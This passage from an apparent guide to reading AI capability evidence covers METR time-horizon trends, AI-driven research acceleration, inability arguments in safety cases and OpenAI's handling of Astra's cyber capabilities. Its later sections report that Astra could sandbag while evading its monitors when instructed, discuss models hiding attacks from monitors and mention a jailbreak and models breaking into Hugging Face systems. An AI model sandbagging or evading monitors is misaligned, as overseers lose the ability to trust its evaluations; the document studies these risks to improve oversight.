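The firm can test a claim about its current model by giving the model more jobs. But when it is deciding whether to hire two programmers or wait for next year's model, it can't test the later model, which doesn't exist yet. It has to rely on how much each past model improved on the ones before it, and each past model is a single data point, however many tasks it attempted.

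The projection relies on a small sample of models. METR's enlarged suite had 228 tasks, but METR used it to re-estimate the horizons of only 14 models. Adding tasks would make each model's estimate more precise but would not enlarge the sample. The projection also assumes that whatever drove past improvement will continue at the same rate, which results from existing models cannot confirm.

### Computing a doubling time

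A doubling time says how long it takes for the horizon of the leading models to double. For two models it is

T = d / log₂(h₂/h₁)

where d is the time between their releases and h₁ and h₂ are their horizons. In METR's January 2026 figures, the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has one of 320 minutes. The horizon grew 91-fold, or 6.5 doublings, in 986 days, so it doubled every 151 days on average.

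Starting from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 would give a doubling time of 116 days. That version's horizon was 3.6 minutes, almost the same as the first version's, but it came out eight months later. METR makes the result less dependent on any two models by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of many models' horizons against their release dates. If the line rises by *b* doublings a day, the doubling time is 1/*b* days. For models released since 2023, METR's line gives 131 days.

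A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a particular date, and found that both fitted the data on models up to March 2025 much worse than the exponential did. It rejects an S-shaped curve because the growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For the same reason, a good exponential fit is little evidence that no ceiling exists.

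### Twelve months ahead at three rates

METR's headline doubling time has shortened twice. In March 2025 it was about seven months, for models released since 2019. In January 2026 it was 131 days, for models released since 2023, and in November the update by Kinniment and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months. With a doubling time of T months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. The table applies each rate to a model with a 12-hour horizon. The last column shows the predicted success rate on an eight-hour task, using the curve from the earlier section with a slope of 0.6.

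| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Horizon after 12 months | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 39 hours | 72% |
| January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 83 hours | 80% |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10.1 times | 121 hours | 84% |

The model starts with a 56 per cent success rate on eight-hour tasks. If most of the firm's jobs are that long, the choice of trend matters less than the projected horizons suggest. It matters much more for someone asking when a model could complete a month-long project, because over two years the horizon would grow 11-fold at the slowest rate and 102-fold at the fastest.

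Projections from even a single trend span a wide range. METR's interval for its January estimate of the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which means growth of 4.8 to 10.6 times in a year. The starting point is uncertain too. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The growth rate also depends on how many tokens the evaluator allows, since newer models gain more from large budgets.

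The three headline figures cover different periods and use different tasks, so they don't by themselves show that progress sped up throughout. In January, METR also calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, which is shorter than November's 3.6 months (about 110 days). When it combined the new horizons with the old ones for models from before 2023, the trend since 2019 still had a doubling time of about seven months. The evidence that growth has been faster since 2023 than before is fairly strong, but the evidence that it sped up again during 2026 is much weaker.

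### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models eventually outgrow any one suite, as they did when METR's stopped giving reliable measurements above 16 hours. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It uses the same idea as item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of questions:

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

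C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b describes how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability.

Suppose models A and B score 60 and 95 per cent on an easy benchmark, and B and C score 5 and 50 per cent on a hard one. If both benchmarks have a steepness of 1, B is 2.5 units above A, and C is 2.9 units above B. C is therefore about 5.5 units above A, although neither benchmark measures all three models well.

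The scale can also affect the apparent pace of progress. If the hard benchmark has a steepness of 2, C is only 1.5 units above B. If the models came out a year apart, progress sped up slightly under the first assumption and slowed sharply under the second. With many models and benchmarks, the scores help determine the steepness, but they help least at the top of the scale, where few benchmarks can still separate the models.

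### The dispute over units

A critic can object that capability scales of this kind have no natural unit. Nobody can say whether ten points at the top of an index represent as much capability as ten points lower down, whereas a kilogram is the same amount anywhere on a weighing scale. Multiplying every score by a constant would not change a claim such as "progress is twice as fast". But stretching the top of the scale would turn a steady rise into an accelerating one while keeping the models in the same order.

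One reply is that some other measures have natural units, such as hours of human work or dollars of revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In the 2026 data available to him, it was growing at an annual rate of 8 times, and the choice of scale can't explain this rise in the growth rate.

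The mix of companies might explain part of the acceleration in revenue, though. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with 90 per cent of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic starts with 10 per cent and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. Revenue also depends on prices and sales, so it is an indirect measure of what models can do.

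Hours of human work are a closer measure of capability, but Nguyen and Fithian found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not increase difficulty by equal amounts. Very long tasks may also be easier than their length suggests. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, argues that many large software projects can be partly divided. A team can split a month-long project into pieces, while a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide. If a model that can do 80-hour tasks could also divide larger projects and coordinate the pieces, its horizon in hours might rise sharply without much change in its underlying ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two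 months. A colleague suggested measuring the calendar time a large team would need, which would track the difficulty of the work more closely.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The dispute over units matters for the most discussed trend of late 2026, the speedup of AI research by AI. Anthropic's safety policy commits it to watching for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document containing that statement expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

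METR published its own findings in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

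METR found that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

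METR also went beyond these scores, judging that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on this point and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought that causes other than AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025.

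Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can recalculate the 1.9 from the published scores, but they have to take the 80 per cent largely on trust.

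In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A jump or a steeper trend

The published scores fit more than one explanation. Anthropic may have made a single large advance, after which progress may have returned to its old rate, or the rate itself may have doubled, in which case the lead over the old trend keeps growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos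 followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the points well.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, offers another explanation. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's rate therefore doubled once. Perhaps Anthropic's speedup came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, as OpenAI's seems to have done, but arrived later. In that case, progress would continue at the new rate, but there would be no reason to expect the rate to double again.

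If AI is causing the speed-up, by contrast, better models could speed up the research that produces still better models. METR's 80 per cent estimate supports this view, but it is based on evidence that is not public.

### What commentators built on the assessment

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons from METR's factor of two to a much larger effect on researchers. Models improve because developers use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. Call the growth from these two sources c and s. If total growth, s + c, doubles while c stays the same, the growth from better methods has to rise by a factor of

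(2(s + c) − c)/s = 2 + c/s

The factor is 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as better methods, and 3 if the two contributed equally. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and progress on methods is proportional to the product of their square roots, then making progress 2 to 3 times as fast through labour alone would take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that it would take roughly 10 times as much. Anthropic staff had said about 12 times in informal polls, but METR gave those answers little weight because the staff had not thought about them for long.

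Each step in this chain magnifies any error in the first number. With METR's low figure of 1.3 in place of 2, the same formulas give about twice as much labour. With the high figure of 3, they give 16 to 25 times as much, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Cotra calls the estimate of 10 very uncertain, and describes the further conclusion, superintelligence within a year, as a naive extrapolation.

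The AI Futures Project used the assessment to revise its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when AI systems will be so good at research that a company would rather keep them than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gave a date in 2027. Extrapolating employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The forecasters' own model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. All of the forecasters now think 2027 is likely if nobody deliberately slows development.

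Similar answers from several methods are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of the methods share an input. If METR's estimate is too high, the straight-line forecast and the restricted model will both give dates that are too early.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss has a more natural unit than an index. It measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. At each point in a text, the evaluator records the probability that the model gave to the fragment that came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

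In November OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models, all tested on the same unseen sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by roughly 2 per cent a year before the bend and 14 per cent a year after it.

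This pattern could not come from a benchmark running out of hard questions, because the test stayed the same throughout. But the steep part of the line covers less than a year and may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, much of the fall is delayed progress, and the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up.

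Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

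The measures can also disagree in the other direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) covers a METR research note from December on why OpenAI's loss shows a sudden change in trend while two capability indices, including Epoch AI's, do not. METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. So far, a sevenfold acceleration in loss is not good evidence that what models can do has accelerated as much.

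### The record of past forecasts

One way to judge a trend is to apply it to the data forecasters had at the time and compare the projection with how later models performed. The table makes this comparison using METR's published rates.

| Starting model | Doubling time used | Time ahead | Projected horizon | What METR later found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour | 7 months | 9 months | 2.4 hours | About 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
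| Claude Opus 4.5, 5 hours | 131 days | 2.5 months | 7.5 hours | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours | 131 days | About 7 months | 37 hours | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra) |

The first projection was too low by a factor of two. The second was also low, but within the very wide interval for Opus 4.6. The third was close, although METR used a new suite for the later model, and its "working week" may not be a 50 per cent horizon. Most of the bias seems to have disappeared once forecasters adopted the faster rate.

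In January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Five weeks later METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four of them reliably. On 5 March Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

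The January forecast looks too low, since METR measured recent models at about a working week on its new suite by November. The March revision may turn out slightly too high. Getting from 12 hours in February to 100 in December would take a doubling every 3.3 months, but METR's later rate of one doubling every 3.6 months gives about 82 hours. METR may not be able to measure that difference reliably.

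Many other forecasters underestimated AI progress, as Cotra did in January. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have strong records on other subjects, missed by the most, along with the public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2026 was 32 per cent, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

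Specialists also underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues estimate that by November AI had made progress there 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had forecast a probability below 4 per cent for a speed-up that large, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

### Whether to raise the next forecast

The argument for raising a forecast is that unbiased forecasters should err in both directions. When forecasters using different methods nearly all guess too low, they probably share a fault, such as giving too much weight to the slow growth before 2023. Unless they correct it, their next forecasts will probably be too low as well.

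But the misses are not independent, because Todd's forecasters were all predicting the same 18 months. One unexpected burst of progress could have made them all wrong. Like results on tasks from a single family, a hundred of their errors may carry little more information than a few. If the burst came from a cause that will not recur, such as OpenAI fixing its pretraining, raising the next forecast to match would make it too high.

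Someone who still projects a doubling every seven months should switch to a faster rate. But a doubling time of 3.6 months already includes the faster growth, so also doubling the resulting forecast because past forecasts were too low would count the same evidence twice. With that doubling time, it makes more sense to widen the range, particularly upwards if AI may be speeding up its own development.

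Forecasts about ordinary work may instead overestimate progress. Naam reports that the length of task OpenAI's staff could hand over to AI with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Raising every forecast because models had beaten expectations on FrontierMath would have made this one less accurate.

The firm can start its own record with the fixed set of 100 private jobs that it reruns each month. Suppose reviewers accepted 40 of the old model's results and 50 of its successor's, while the published horizon doubled. One comparison is weak evidence about the next model, but it is a better guide than the published trend alone to how much a doubling improves results on the firm's jobs.

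## Judging a claim that a system cannot do something

Safety decisions often depend on projecting what a model will fail to do. A developer that releases a model without special safeguards is usually relying on an inability claim, which is a claim that the model cannot do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. Such a claim goes well beyond a report that the model failed in testing.

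### Why failures prove less than successes

One genuine success shows that a system can sometimes do a task under the test conditions, but one failure doesn't show that it can't. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30 per cent, an evaluator who stopped after three attempts would have had a 34 per cent chance of seeing only failures.

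A reported success disproves a claim that a system cannot do something only if the success is genuine. Riegler and colleagues had copies of a small model make 225 attempts to get harmful instructions out of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. An AI judge rated 40 per cent of the attempts successful. One of the researchers then read every supposed success and found no usable harmful content. The judge had often given credit for neatly structured refusals.

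How much a failure proves depends on how likely the tests were to reveal the ability. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the system has the ability, and s the probability that the tests would reveal it if so. If the tests find nothing, the remaining probability is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a system has an ability. If the system fails thorough tests that would reveal the ability 80 per cent of the time, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. If it fails weak tests that would reveal the ability only 30 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 15 per cent. One genuine success in either kind of test would raise it to 100 per cent.

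### The premises of an inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three kinds of argument that developers use in safety cases: that the model lacks the dangerous ability (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment).

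To get from failed tests to inability, a developer needs all of these premises:

- The feared activity requires the tested tasks, or is harder than they are.
- The testers made as much effort as a real user could.
- The failures came from the model and not from the set-up.
- The model performed as well as it could.
- The result leaves a margin for improvements made after the test.

If each of the five premises had a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about 59 per cent. If any premise is false, the tests no longer support the claim, though this doesn't mean the system is dangerous.

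### Tasks that the feared activity depends on

ExploitBench tests whether a model can write exploits for software flaws that people have already found. Attacking a well-protected system through an unknown flaw is harder, because the attacker has to find the flaw first. A model that failed all of ExploitBench would therefore probably fail at the harder task too. A perfect score would be poor evidence that a model could do the harder task, because the benchmark doesn't test whether it can find unknown flaws.

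But "harder" here means harder for people, and a model may find the supposedly easier task more difficult. It may also reach the same goal without the tested step. Evaluators can reduce these problems by testing steps that every known route to the goal requires, and by checking whether any earlier model did the hard task while failing the easy one. They cannot test for threats that nobody has thought of. Stelling and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies and found that most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

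People can also supply what the model lacks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons that concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce specialist such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Failure at laboratory planning that the team could do itself is not evidence that the model is below the threshold, so the tests have to cover the specialist's part of the work.

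### The effort of a real user

A model that fails in a simple setup may succeed in a better one. Riegler and colleagues planted nine flaws in a program and tested a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer. The model found all nine when it worked inside a pipeline that included a search for suspicious code patterns, a collection of handmade exploits and a tool for confirming crashes. Without the handmade components, it triggered none of the crashes needed to confirm a flaw.

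Almost all of the ability belonged to the pipeline, so it would be wrong to conclude that the small model is a skilled hacker. The zero also doesn't show that nobody could find these flaws with the model's help. Riegler and colleagues cite research in which the same model scored between 20 and 80 per cent on 89 command-line tasks, depending on the scaffold.

Evaluators cannot try everything that thousands of users will try over several months, but they can specify which users the claim is about, give the testers similar money, skill and time, and report whether the results were still improving at the end. Even developers have missed simple steps. Anthropic (2026) has acknowledged on its policy page that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It considered the risk that it had substantially underestimated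 its models to be low.

### Failures of the set-up

A missing file or a broken tool can make any model look incapable. Reviewers can find many such faults by reading transcripts, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its review, but they may miss a fault that leaves no obvious trace. A better safeguard is a positive control, a run that ought to succeed. If a human expert completes the task with the same environment and tools as the model, the environment did not make the task impossible.

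The scoring rule needs a similar check. In the test with nine planted flaws, the small model working without the handmade components scored zero when Riegler and colleagues counted only confirmed crashes, and two when they gave credit for citing the right line of code. That record gives some support to the claim that the model cannot confirm these flaws, but it shows that the claim that the model cannot find any of them is false.

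### A model that holds back

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model that sandbagged perfectly would leave the same record of failures as a model without the ability, so more tests of the same kind would not tell them apart.

Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but this has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sandbag without its monitors detecting it when OpenAI instructed it to evade them. This is weak evidence that Astra sandbags without such instructions, especially since it was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions in other tests. But evaluators can't conclude that Astra tried its best just because its reasoning shows no signs of sandbagging.

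OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on testing for dangerous abilities, offers two responses to a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. OpenAI can find a test that overcomes the problem, or it can assume a conservative upper bound based on results where the model did not hold back. For example, if a model did suspiciously badly on one set of hacking tasks, OpenAI could assume that the model's ability there matched its best result on similar tasks. The second response only works if the evaluator has some results it can trust.

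Arguments that a system cannot do something can depend on one another. The August 2026 *Risk Report* from Anthropic argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It listed as limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believed or change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thought. A model's failures on other tests are better evidence of inability if it cannot deceive its testers, but the evidence that it cannot deceive them also comes from tests.

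### A safety margin

Users keep improving their prompts and tools after a test, and a developer may train the model further. Stelling and colleagues therefore recommend setting thresholds with a safety margin, so that safeguards are ready before the model gains the dangerous ability.

A margin can look larger than it is. Suppose an attack would take an expert 40 hours and the model has a 50 per cent time horizon of 10 hours. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, the model has a 30 per cent chance of completing the attack. A 5 per cent chance would require a horizon of about 18 minutes. If better tools or a larger budget lengthened that horizon sevenfold, the chance would rise to 14 per cent. These figures assume that the curve keeps its shape far from the 50 per cent point. It may not, which is another reason for a generous margin.

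Nobody has a reliable way to choose the size of the safety buffer an inability claim needs. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer to allow for further scaling between tests. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had used rough predictions instead. One practical answer is to give an inability claim an expiry date, and to withdraw the claim sooner if someone publishes a much better scaffold or the developer trains the model further.

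### How safety frameworks word their thresholds

The wording of a threshold determines which claim the evidence has to support. This table compares four thresholds from the current policies of OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Threshold | What crosses it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical cybersecurity | A model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help | What the system could do |
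| OpenAI: Critical self-improvement | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Ability, or observed progress |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much likelier is plausibly within the system's ability | What nobody can rule out |
| Anthropic: automated research | Models could replace all of its researchers at competitive cost, or it observes or expects AI-driven progress at double the earlier rate | Ability, observed progress or a forecast |

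To stay below a threshold about what a system could do, a developer must argue convincingly that the system lacks the ability. If the threshold requires only that the ability be plausible, doubt about whether the system lacks it is enough to trigger precautions. Anthropic adds that a safety case may be simple at first and rest mainly on the limits of a system's abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the case will probably also need restrictions, monitoring and evidence about how the system tends to behave.

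If a threshold includes forecasts, a model can also cross it before succeeding at anything new. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. On 9 November, the company wrote that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met its threshold for automated research, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

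The two statements are compatible because only the first includes models that do not exist yet. Counting expectations makes sense when the evidence comes late. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research that caused it is over, and Anthropic had told investors that it had recognised a past acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders have little to check, because the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

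Much of the wording in company policies still leaves room for judgement. In Stelling and colleagues' review, all 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable meaning. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy but still says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold refers to "many" critical systems without giving a number.

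The companies also differ in what they promise to do at a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current policy recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" for safety, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard if other developers do not.

In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. Since August 2026, as Riegler and colleagues describe, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models itself and restrict their availability if necessary. The Commission may therefore check a developer's claim that its model cannot do something,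 using tests that the developer did not design.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. OpenAI made the decision before testing was finished, and its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases the decision on preliminary results from the previous few days and on expert assessments.

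OpenAI immediately tightened security around the model, monitored every use of it as an agent, and paused any work with it that did not meet the new controls. It also arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, some training and evaluation continued under the stricter controls, so OpenAI treated the ability as possibly present without stopping all work on the model.

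Later tests settled the question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this version, Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

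Those two flaws are stronger evidence than the perfect score, because the model could not have memorised them and the threshold is about unknown flaws. Experts then set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Whether these results cover "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, but it was no longer reasonable to say that Astra "cannot" develop such attacks.

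The precautions were burdensome. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring took roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the monitored models. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. Some of this burden resulted from a separate incident, in which other OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work.

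Astra did have the ability, so the precautions were needed. But one correct decision doesn't show how often developers restrict models that turn out to be harmless. To estimate that, someone would need to follow up every case in which a developer could not rule out an ability.

A precaution can also take much less effort. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

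### False reassurance and needless restriction

A developer can wrongly conclude that a model is safe, or restrict a model that lacks the ability. Let L be the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, and C the cost of restricting a harmless one. If restriction prevents the loss, it is the better choice when the probability that the model has the ability exceeds

C / (C + L)

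Suppose L is $5 billion. If needless restriction would cost $50 million, the developer should restrict the model at any probability above 1 per cent. If it would cost $500 million, the cut-off is about 9 per cent. In the earlier example, the probability was 5 per cent after thorough tests and 15 per cent after weak ones. At the higher cost, the developer would be justified in releasing the model only after the thorough tests. Better testing can therefore prevent needless restriction as well as false reassurance.

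Restricting a model also does harm that is easy to leave out of C. In June 2026 a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood the trigger to be a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws, and replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. After its researchers tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong", the government lifted the directive on 30 June, with conditions on how Anthropic would handle later risks.

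Riegler and colleagues treat this as a dispute about measurement, because there was no agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what people could already do. If it added very little, customers lost access for about three weeks in return for very little protection. A test of a feared ability should therefore include a baseline, such as what the same user can do with an older public model.

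One objection to inability arguments is that no test can meet their standard of proof, because there is always another prompt or scaffold to try. If so, "we cannot rule out this capability" is true of every model, and a rule based on that statement would restrict them all.

This is right about proof, but a safety decision doesn't need proof. OpenAI had been willing to place earlier models below its Critical threshold, so its use of the phrase did distinguish between models. A claim becomes testable when it states who would use the model, with what resources, and how rarely they would succeed. For example, evidence can support the claim that "a team of three experts with $100,000 and a month would complete this attack less than 5 per cent of the time". Such a claim still depends on the other premises, and it will be hardest to defend for models close to the threshold.

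### When monitoring can replace part of the argument

Monitoring after release can partly make up for uncertainty about real users' effort and later improvements, because the developer can see what people manage to do with the model. It helps only if the developer can detect harm in time to stop it. In OpenAI's internal system, detectors check the model's activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

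A monitoring team that responds within an hour may be able to interrupt an attack that takes several days, but it would be too late to stop a ten-minute data theft unless an automatic safeguard blocked it first. Monitoring also cannot replace evidence that a model is unable to carry out an attack if one success could cause irreversible harm. If a monitor stops 90 per cent of attacks and 20 people each try once, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one gets through. That risk may be tolerable for fraud but not for a biological weapon. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, users can run it where the developer cannot see or stop them.

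The monitor must also work when the model tries to evade it. Since Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to, an absence of alerts is weak evidence that it did nothing wrong. A developer can measure how often the monitor catches attacks by staging some that it ought to catch. If it catches 57 of 60, its detection rate for attacks like those is probably between 86 and 98 per cent. The model should try to hide what it is doing in some of the staged attacks, because a monitor may miss most of these even if it catches nearly every careless one.

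## Stating a result so that record and projection stay apart

Many doctors, lawyers and officials learn what AI can do from academic papers, often only from the abstracts. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited how well those papers reflect the AI systems available when the research was done. The audit searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that mentioned language models. Of the 112,303 papers found, 18,574 tested a named model on practical work in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education.

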